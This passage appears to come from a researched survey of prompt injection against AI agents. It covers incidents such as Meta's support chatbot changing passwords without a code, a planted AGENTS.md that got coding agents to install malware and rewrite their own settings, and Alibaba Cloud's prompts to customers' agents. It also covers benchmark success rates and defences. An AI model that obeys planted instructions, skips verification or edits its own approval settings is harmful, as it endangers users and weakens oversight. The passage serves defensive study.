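*Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 2026) describes a similar route to the npm package of OpenAI's Codex. The attack also starts with a prompt injection in a job that sorts issues, but the attacker's code then has to escape from a sandbox before it can poison the cache. This was security research, not an attack on Codex's users.

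### Meta's support chatbot

The people who took over accounts through Meta's customer service chatbot needed far less skill. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), drawing on a report by 404 Media, reports that they asked the chatbot to change the email address on someone else's account. When it asked for a security code, they persuaded it to change the password without one. They used a VPN, a service that hides a user's real location, to appear near the account's owner and avoid a location check. Their targets included the accounts of Barack Obama, the US Space Force and the cosmetics chain Sephora.

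This was direct prompt injection, but it did more harm than the hijacking of the remote-work bot. Meta's chatbot had authority over other people's accounts, so the victims were people who had never spoken to it. Meta could prevent this with an ordinary check that makes the software that changes passwords require a valid code. Attackers would then gain nothing by persuading the model to skip that step.

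### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (Marc David, 2026) describes an indirect attack on a Forever Security customer, which the company reported on 22 October 2026. The company's software had stopped a coding agent from installing function-color, a malicious npm package. The instruction to install it came from a file called AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder. Programmers put files with this name in their projects to tell coding agents how to work, for example which tests to run.

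The 13 KB file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Help Net Security reports that its length and dull tone helped the attack, because agents refuse a short request to install the package. The package belonged to a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. The file was written for Codex, so someone other than a researcher had evidently prepared an attack on a particular coding agent.

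Forever then ran its own tests, and much of the press coverage is about those results.

| | On the customer's computer | In Forever's tests |
|---|---|---|
| How the file arrived | Unknown | A web page saved a file to the Downloads folder without asking |
| Installing the package | An agent tried, and Forever's software stopped it | Codex did so in more than 90% of attempts, mostly with a harmless substitute |
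| Attack on Claude Code | None reported | Claude Code followed a different file, written by Forever, about half the time |
| Stolen login tokens | None reported | Forever captured a token from Claude Code and used it to take over the account |

*Forever* ran the real package only once, in an isolated virtual machine. The other tests used a substitute that opened the calculator. Codex also changed its own settings for the whole computer, so every later session ran the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened.

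The test on Claude Code used a file that presented an attacker's server as a company's internal gateway. Claude Code saved the server's address in its settings, then sent its requests and the user's login token there. The server could then pose as the model and tell the agent to run commands. In about a fifth of the tests, Forever got its code to run in the same session. Claude's 50% and Codex's 90% are not a fair comparison because the two products were tested with different files containing different requests.

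Forever assumes that the customer's file came from a website, though nobody found the site. The assumption is plausible because browsers can save downloads without asking where to put them. According to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*, BleepingComputer confirmed with a harmless file that a page can trigger such a download. The attack also needs someone to start an agent in the Downloads folder. About half of Forever's customers had done this at least once, though companies that buy software to monitor their agents probably use agents more than most.

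The researchers overstate their case when they say that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, on the grounds that an agent is supposed to follow the instruction file in its folder. In both tests the agent changed its own settings, and Microsoft treated the same behaviour in GitHub Copilot as a flaw and fixed it. A vendor could also refuse to treat the Downloads folder as a trusted project. Codex already ignores instruction files in folders it doesn't trust, but it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. Forever advises people not to start an agent in Downloads and to read any instruction file they didn't write. Anyone who finds a planted file should replace their login tokens.

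Other criminals use coding agents without having to fool a model. The security company Tenable describes malware that searches a developer's computer for coding agents by name and adds a command to the settings of each one it finds, so that the malware runs every time the developer starts a session. Google Cloud describes a malicious file of project tasks, disguised as part of a coding challenge, and links it to a known group of attackers. When someone opens the project in an editor such as VS Code, the file tries to download and run code. The attacker supplies this file with the project, whereas the attack in Rehberger's work on Copilot needed an agent to edit a file.

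### Large counts and what they are shares of

Case reports show that attacks happen, but not how common they are. To estimate this, researchers scan large numbers of web pages or software components. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite a Google measurement showing a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026. These figures don't measure how many agents read or obeyed the planted injections, and one injection on a popular page may matter more than thousands on pages that nobody visits.

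Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, and collections of MCP servers and agent skills between July and October 2026. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with programs attached, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Among the components it flagged as suspicious, Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning (instructions hidden in a tool's description) in 22% of the MCP servers and 26% of the skills.

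Those percentages can easily mislead, because they are not shares of all servers or all skills. If, to take an invented figure, Ox had flagged one server in a hundred, the servers with injections would make up

$$0.01 \times 0.22 = 0.0022$$

or 0.22% of the total. The published figures don't include the number flagged, so nobody can calculate the real share from them.

The percentages are more useful for comparing methods of attack. Code that runs as soon as someone installs or loads a component appeared in 16% of the flagged MCP servers and none of the flagged skills, so written instructions to the agent were more common than this older method in both groups. Ox also found that 44% of the flagged skills told agents to send data out. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss these skills, because the agent steals the data using permissions it already has.

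Asking for approval again whenever a tool description changes would have caught the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration. But Ox's findings suggest it would miss most malicious components, because 82% of them were already malicious in the first version Ox saw, leaving no harmless version to compare with. Checking the code is often impossible too, because 67% of the servers ran on computers controlled by their publishers.

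In a smaller study, Koi Security checked 2,857 skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, and found that 341 of them, or 12%, were malicious, according to jessicar, in *Abuse of AI agents*. Many belonged to one coordinated campaign and contained instructions for the user or the agent to install a supposedly necessary program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency. The 12% counts each skill once, however many times people installed it, so the malicious share of installs could be very different. One malicious skill had become the most downloaded on the site. At the time, anyone could upload a skill to ClawHub without a review. The site has since added automatic virus scans.

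Ox, Koi, Forever, Tenable and StepSecurity sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to look for threats and to present them as serious. They also have access to computers and files that academic researchers rarely see, so much of the evidence about real attacks comes from them. Outsiders can check a count more easily if the company publishes how many components it examined, how many it flagged and why.

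Counts can also measure how exposed agents are before anyone attacks them. Some websites offer a file called llms.txt, which tells language models where to find things on the site. In *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, Schneier reports on researchers who found 8,265 such files, 120 of which pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published test packages that contacted their server when run. A computer at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server within an hour, and a few dozen more followed over time. Records of what started the installations showed that coding agents, including Claude and Codex, were involved.

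This resembles the trick with invented package names, except that the mistake is on a website and the agent copies it correctly. The experiment shows that agents inside large companies install packages because a text file names them, which was the main uncertainty about Lanyado's download count. The researchers meant no harm, and their results aren't evidence that criminals have registered such names.

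### Injections from programmers and a cloud company

Some people plant prompt injections to keep agents away. Hackaday reports that several maintainers of open-source projects, annoyed by AI coding assistants, put hostile instructions in their AGENTS.md files. The maintainers of jqwik, a tool for testing software, made the program's output tell coding agents to delete the user's jqwik tests, and used special characters to hide this instruction from people. It is unclear whether any agent has obeyed.

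In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud admitted to doing something similar. A developer posting as ZengLeiPro had been using an agent with the company's official command-line tool, which lets customers manage their rented servers and databases. After about an hour, some requests began to return a long block of English text instead of an answer. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text contained a request for the agent to send back the user's login name, email address and internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's model, task, instructions and tools.

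To rule out that someone else had inserted the text, the developer repeated the request with a separate program that checked the server's identity. The reply came from Alibaba Cloud's own address with a valid certificate. He got the text only when his request carried the exact label the official tool uses to identify itself. He ran these checks only on his own computer, and another user couldn't reproduce the result, but Alibaba Cloud then confirmed the practice.

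On 2 December, Alibaba Cloud said the prompts were a security measure. It said a user's agent had been sending requests at a high rate, and Alibaba Cloud's system had blocked them and asked for details to help it recognise automated abuse. The company promised to stop returning such measures as prompts. Its explanation doesn't fully fit the developer's tests, in which a single request was enough to trigger a prompt, though his earlier hour of heavy use may have marked his account. He sent none of the requested information, and there is no evidence that anyone else's agent did. The company has not said whether it received any.

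The cloud provider addressed its request to the agent, which might have answered without the user ever seeing it. Detecting abuse is a legitimate aim, but a provider can ask its customers for information openly. The request also came through the official tool of a provider the user had chosen, so a defence that trusts tool results from well-known companies would have let it through.

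## Controlled tests of attacks and defences

Controlled tests can show how often an attack works over repeated attempts, and they let researchers compare models and defences under the same conditions. Reports of real attacks, such as the prompts Alibaba Cloud sent to its customers' agents, rarely show a success rate.

### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal. An attack with a low success rate can still be likely to succeed eventually, because attackers can usually try again. If the attempts are independent and each has a success rate of $p$, the formula for repeated retrieval, $1-(1-p)^n$, also gives the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts. With a success rate of 1%, that chance is 63% over 100 attempts.

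For an attack with several steps, the chances multiply, as in the EchoLeak estimate. Suppose half of an attacker's emails pass a filter, the model obeys one in five of those, and one in ten of the resulting requests gets out (all invented figures):

$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

A stricter filter that let through only a quarter of the emails would cut the total to 0.5%, but the attacker could offset this by sending twice as many. A defence that reduces any one factor to zero stops the attack however many emails the attacker sends.

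In practice, repeated attack attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on this Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have risen to 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

The likely reason is that some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Suppose half of all tasks can't be attacked, and each attempt on the other half succeeds 2% of the time. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded on only 43% of the tasks. Attackers who learn from their failures raise this figure, because their later attempts are better.

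The success rate also depends on the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that the 4.7% rate came from coding tasks, and that attacks on the same model never succeeded when it operated a computer through the screen with extended reasoning switched on.

### LogJack: planted commands in cloud logs

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that investigate faults in cloud software by reading its logs, the records that programs keep of their activity and errors. Programs often copy a user's input into an error message, so an attacker can plant text in a log by typing something that causes an error. Shah prepared 42 logs and similar records, 32 with a malicious command and 10 without. In April 2026, each of eight models worked through every record five times. The test software intercepted the models' commands, so nothing harmful ran.

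The models had permission to investigate and fix problems. In a second round, Shah added an instruction to report findings without fixing anything.

| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued the planted command when told not to carry out fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
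| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The measured success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command word for word, but in almost a fifth of the trials it issued a dangerous command of its own after reading the log. Llama issued dangerous commands on 44% of the harmless records, so the attacks did not cause all of its 99.4% under the wider definition, which counts any dangerous command. Sonnet's rate of zero for word-for-word commands comes from 160 trials, so it is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.3%.

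Noticing an attack did not reliably stop a model from obeying it, as Dong and colleagues had found with Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 128 of 160 attacks, compared with Sonnet's 115, but issued the planted command in 14 trials. Gemini once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then issued the rest.

Attacks worked better when they were disguised. GPT-4o resisted a command openly labelled as an override in all five trials, but obeyed one that cited an invented company procedure in all five. Shah wrote every attack by hand and didn't revise them in response to the models, so a determined attacker might do better against the models at the bottom of the table. The harness also accepted any command, whereas a production agent may have more limited tools.

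### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Contestants wrote text for one place in a simulated task, such as the body of an email or a comment in a file. The text had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, leave any sign of it out of its final answer. The competition site hid the models' names, which made it harder for contestants to target a particular company's models. Staff of several of those companies helped design the scenarios and are among the paper's authors.

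Contestants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted for judging, so anyone comparing two success rates has to check what each is a share of. Dziemian and colleagues use the share of all attempts, which ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Contestants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, although only 0.5% of their roughly 12,000 attempts succeeded. The number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded more often when it was operating a computer (1.1%) than when it was calling tools (0.6%), although the automated attacks that VentureBeat describes had never succeeded in computer use. The model's reasoning was switched off in the competition, which may explain some of the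 difference from the automated results.

Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5, the strongest model, often worked on the other models too. The researchers retested 44 of these attacks on the other models, where they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks collected against a Qwen model worked on Opus 4.5. In one family of attacks, attackers told the agent it was inside a simulation. These attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

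Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound, because contestants could see the conversation and knew which action to cause. A real attacker usually has to guess both. But the rates include every failed attempt, even those by beginners, so a skilled attacker with the same information could succeed more often.

### Results in system cards

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, a document describing how they tested it. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, for resistance to prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a benchmark by the company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt figure was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for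 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Although an outside company made the benchmark, Anthropic chose to publish the comparison, in which its own model did best.

A model's attack success rate can vary widely between tests. On the same benchmark, attackers broke the previous version, Opus 4.8, in 0.5% of single attempts. VentureBeat reports that in a coding environment, an automated attacker that adapted to the model succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. In a browser, professional testers had a success rate of about 31% before the safeguards took effect.

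According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no prompt injection attacks succeeded against browser agents running Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software across 129 scenarios. That is a large improvement in the use where Opus 4.8 had done worst. However, 129 scenarios can't rule out a low success rate, and the test covers only the attacks the testers thought of.

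### Why fixed benchmarks and adaptive attacks disagree

Many researchers test a defence with a fixed list of known attacks. An adaptive attacker instead revises the text in response to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

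The automated attacks all repeat a cycle in which a program proposes several texts, tries them on the protected model, scores the results and uses the best ones to write the next batch. One version has a language model rewrite the texts and keeps the most successful, as in breeding. Another trains the attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when an attack works.

The failure of a defence called prompt sandwiching shows why this works. The software repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. On a fixed benchmark, attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The search raised the success rate above 95% by finding texts that presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the request doesn't help against these texts, because the model treats the malicious action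 as part of carrying out the request.

MELON, another defence, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the retrieved text. If the agent makes the same tool calls, the retrieved text must have caused them. The search for attack texts defeated this defence in 76% of cases without information about how MELON works. With that information, the search found texts instructing the model to behave differently when summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%.

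Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. The participants collectively succeeded on every task in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded on 69% of them.

In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same gap on newer models. No attack in a fixed benchmark succeeded against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b or GPT-5.6 Luna. When they trained an attacking model against each, it succeeded 95% of the time against gpt-oss-20b and 36% of the time against Luna.

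The two kinds of test disagree partly because they count successes differently. A fixed test usually gives each attack one chance, while a search counts a task as broken if any of many attempts works. Nasr and colleagues also assumed attackers with a lot of computing power, and when they attacked filters they let the search see the filter's confidence score. Their 90% therefore shows that the defence had weaknesses the fixed list missed, not how likely a given malicious email is to get through. An attacker needs to find only one of those weaknesses. They conclude that a test can never prove a defence secure. At best, it can show that a serious effort to break the defence failed.

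### Training the model to resist

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text. OpenAI researchers proposed one approach, the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. The model learns that the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and that both outrank anything in a tool result.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b this way. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attacked it with two searches, one taken from Nasr and colleagues, that tried up to about 250 texts per task. One search succeeded on 50% of the 40 tasks and the other on 92.5%. Nobody has a version of the model without this training to compare it with, so the test doesn't show how much the hierarchy helped, only that it was not enough to stop these attacks.

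Another approach is to attack a model automatically, collect the texts that work, and train the model on them. In a November 2026 paper, He and colleagues asked whether a more successful attacker produces a better defence. They used two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on two small open models. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. On Llama-3.1-8B, the totals were much closer, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks.

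The researchers then trained each model on each collection, using two methods. In imitation learning, the model copies recorded examples of correct behaviour. In reinforcement learning, it tries tasks and receives a reward when it finishes the user's task without obeying the injection. The researchers tested the trained models with three attacks that had not appeared in training. The table gives the highest success rate among the three and the results for their own attack tool, PIPETTE-Red.

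| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. Each test had only 40 tasks, so one task is worth 2.5 percentage points. The gap in the first row is eight tasks, but the other three gaps are only one or two tasks each and could easily be due to chance. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

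He and colleagues think the attack tools reuse the same few tricks. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can collect more rewards by rewording that trick than by looking for another. Both tools reward variety but measure it by wording. The model then learns to resist thousands of versions of a few tricks.

PIPETTE-Red measures variety by technique instead. It keeps a list of techniques found so far, and a language model grades how well that list explains each new attack, from 0 to 1. The extra reward for an attack is

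$$\text{reward} = s \times (1 - E)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it didn't, and $E$ is the grade. A reworded old trick earns almost nothing. PIPETTE-Red's collection gave the best defence in all four set-ups, though it was also the largest, so the study doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of size. He and colleagues have not checked the grades against human judgement either.

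Training can teach an agent to stop whenever a document looks suspicious, which blocks the attack but also leaves the user's task unfinished. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training and 15% to 16% after imitation on the RL-Hammer or PISmith collections. The full PIPETTE method teaches the agent to check whether the latest tool result contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also gives feedback on individual tokens, so the agent can learn which part of its response was wrong. With this method, both small models completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before training.

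Against searches that adapt to the model, the full PIPETTE method kept the attack success rate between 0% and 10% on the three models tested. This result comes closest to addressing the findings of Nasr and colleagues, but the attacker was weaker than theirs. It used a model with only 4 billion parameters to write its attack texts, and its best success rate against an unprotected Llama-3.1-8B was 17.5%. It broke Meta-SecAlign, an earlier trained defence, on 12.5% of tasks, whereas Nasr and colleagues had reached 96% with a similar search in their own tests. PIPETTE might also do much worse against a stronger attacker.

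Large developers use similar methods. *PISmith* (2026) describes GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI trained alongside the models defending against it, so each had to keep up with the other. OpenAI used it in training GPT-5.6 and reported several times fewer failures than before on its hardest test of direct prompt injection. On the Gray Swan benchmark, which tests indirect injection and where lower scores are better, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0%, barely better than its predecessor's 20.8%. The two tests may measure different abilities, but a gain on one doesn't guarantee a gain on the other.

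### Filters and their cost to legitimate tasks

A filter can stop an attack before it reaches the model by checking the text first. It is also easy to add because the developer doesn't have to change the model.

Most filters are small classifiers trained on known attacks, and they have trouble detecting attacks that look like ordinary work. Shah ran the LogJack records through filters from several providers. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one of the 32 attacks, Google's Model Armor caught none, and Amazon's filter doesn't inspect tool results. The filters detected the same commands when Shah removed the surrounding log text. Google replied that its reward programme doesn't cover ways around its safety filters, however serious.

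Adaptive attacks defeat filters even when the filters check the right text. Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against three filters, including Model Armor, and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. One successful text read like a routine company policy on rescheduling meetings, so, like the EchoLeak email, it was hard for a filter to distinguish from ordinary text. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters because they take few resources and stop careless attackers.

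Filters can also make an assistant much less useful. PromptGuard, a filter from Meta, discards any document it flags, including the parts the user needs. In He and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-4B, it reduced the average success rate of fixed attacks from 33% to 10%, but the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 44% to 26%. An attacker who only wants to stop someone's assistant from working could add suspicious text to a document the victim needs, so that the filter discards it.

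### Separating instructions and data inside the model

Some researchers have tried to make the language model itself separate instructions from data, as a parameterised query does for a database. The software around the model already tracks which tokens came from a tool, so it can mark them in a way that an attacker can't imitate by writing text.

ASIDE separates untrusted text from instructions at the point where tokens enter the network. A model represents each token as a vector, and ASIDE rotates the vectors of untrusted tokens by 90 degrees. The word "send" in an email then starts out as a different vector from "send" in the user's request, and the model learns in training to treat only the one in the request as an instruction.

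Shilov and colleagues instead change the model's attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens. A model has many attention heads, each of which gives every earlier token a weight $w_j$, and the weights add up to 1. Their method, Heads of Security, multiplies each weight by a gate $g_j$ between 0 and 1 that depends on whether the token is trusted, and then rescales the weights:

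$$w'_j = \frac{g_j w_j}{\sum_i g_i w_i}$$

If a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and a planted command, gates of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text reduce the command's share from 50% to 9%. Training sets the gates separately for each head, so heads that help the model follow instructions can give little weight to an email while others still process its content. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the training adjusts only 46,080 numbers.

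The researchers trained attacking models with RL-Hammer against several versions of gpt-oss-20b. The best attacker succeeded 97% of the time against the original, 85% against a version trained with SecAlign (the recipe behind Meta-SecAlign), and 10% against the version with gates. On the Llama model, the three rates were 99%, 82% and 1%. The gates also made the model's internal representation of tool results more accurate, which fits the view that role confusion is a cause of prompt injection.

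An attacker with access to the model's weights could still break the gates, though reaching a 50% success rate took about three times as much computing as it did for the original gpt-oss-20b. That may deter some attackers, but it is not a lasting barrier. The gates also depend on the software labelling text correctly, and they can't help when the user wants the agent to follow outside instructions, such as those for installing a package.

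The gated Llama model did almost as well as the original on general knowledge and mathematics, but on AgentDyn, a test in which agents have to adjust their plans as they go, it completed only 18% of tasks, down from 34%. With gates, gpt-oss-20b also warned the user about only 3% of injected emails, down from 11%, probably because it attended less to them.

ASIDE did much worse. The gpt-oss-20b version lost most of its ability to call tools, completing about 10% of tasks in AgentDojo and almost none in three other tests. Shilov and colleagues had to adapt ASIDE to this model themselves, so the failure may come from the adaptation. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't add them.

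### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, leaves the model unchanged and controls what happens around it. As He and colleagues describe it, one model plans the work without seeing any untrusted text, and another reads the untrusted text without having any tools. Maria's request for a summary of her morning mail would go as follows:

1. The planning model reads Maria's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the morning's messages, has them summarised and displays the result.
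2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the messages. The planning model doesn't see them.
3. The reading model summarises the messages, including the attacker's. It may believe the paragraph asking for the price list, but it can't search files or send email.
4. The software displays the summary and stops. The program has no step that looks for a price list, and the attacker had no way to add one.

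The attacker can still affect the data. The reading model might write a false summary or leave out an important message. The danger is greater if Maria asks the assistant to send the price list to the address in a customer's email, because the program then includes a step that sends a file, and an attacker who wrote the email could supply their own address. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each piece of data came from, so that the software can apply rules such as asking Maria before it sends a confidential file to an address from an outside message.

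He and colleagues compared CaMeL with other defences on AgentDojo, using Qwen3-4B and fixed attacks.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed without an attack | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 61.9% | 44.5% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 17.1% | 60.8% | 49.1% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 63.9% | 25.5% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 54.6% | 37.7% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 63.9% | 33.8% |
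| CaMeL | 1.7% | 57.7% | 37.1% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 65.0% | 57.9% |

PIPETTE did better than CaMeL in every column, but its 0.5% describes how a trained model responded to certain texts, and someone may find a text it responds to differently. In CaMeL, the planning model fixes the plan without reading the attacker's text, so no wording of that text can add a step. CaMeL's remaining 1.7% may include attacks that worked by changing the data used in a permitted step. The comparison was also run by PIPETTE's own developers, He and colleagues, on a much smaller model than most companies would use for planning.

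CaMeL's main drawback is inflexibility. Many tasks can't be planned in advance, because the right next step depends on what the agent reads. When Rehberger asked Devin to look into a problem report, for example, the full plan depended on the report's contents. If the planner may revise its plan after reading outside text, an attacker can again use that text to change the plan.

Microsoft's related system, FIDES, controls where information from each source may go. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as one of several layers of defence, alongside filters and special system prompts.

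### Permissions, sandboxes and approval

Limiting an agent's permissions stops an attack even after the model has obeyed the attacker. Shah recommends giving a debugging agent only the tools it needs. An agent that can read logs but can't run commands can't be used to take over a server, whatever the logs contain. Removing the ability to run commands is a much stronger defence than telling the agent not to run them. That instruction worked on most models in LogJack, but Llama 3.3 70B still issued the planted command in 30% of trials.

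The drawback is that a person has to carry out the fix. Read access can also be harmful if the agent can send out what it reads, so permission limits have to remove at least one of Willison's three conditions for data theft.

A sandbox also limits the harm after the model has obeyed an attacker's instructions. OpenClaw's sandbox completely stopped the worm that Zhang and colleagues tested, though they didn't measure how much useful work it also prevented. Each exception programmers need, such as permission to download packages, gives an attacker something to use. Researchers have also found ways out of several sandboxes.

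Human approval requires a person to confirm the model's tool call before it runs. Shah suggests letting the agent read without approval, blocking shell commands and changes to access rights, and requiring approval for other changes. Shah expects that these rules would have prevented most of the LogJack attacks, but did not test the rules.

User approval has to come before the agent acts, because a user who checks only the agent's final answer can miss an attack. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if that answer gave no sign of it, and contestants managed this thousands of times. The approval request must also show what the agent is about to do. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the attack pushed the stolen text out of view. The software must also prevent the agent from changing the approval settings, since several coding agents could turn approval off by editing a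 file.

None of these tests measured how often people approve a harmful request. That rate probably depends on how often the software requests approval, because someone who has approved fifty harmless commands in a morning is unlikely to read the next one closely.

### Fixing the model or limiting the harm

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. David C of the NCSC takes the same view. The results for Claude Opus 5 are the best evidence against it, since they show that developers can make successful attacks much rarer. But even a low success rate leaves a risk when the attacker can keep trying. At 0.2% per attempt, 500 independent attempts would give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success, and sending 500 emails costs almost nothing.

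Dziemian and colleagues conclude from their competition that developers need to restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text away from decisions about which tools to use. These measures are useful however well the model resists attacks. In LogJack, the weakest model obeyed 86% of the planted commands, but it could not have changed any settings if its tools had been read-only. A model that obeys one command in 500 can still leak a confidential file if it can read the file and send it.

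These limits are only as reliable as the software that enforces them, which has flaws of its own. Developers can at least find and fix those flaws like other software bugs, as Microsoft did with the file-copying tool in Semantic Kernel.
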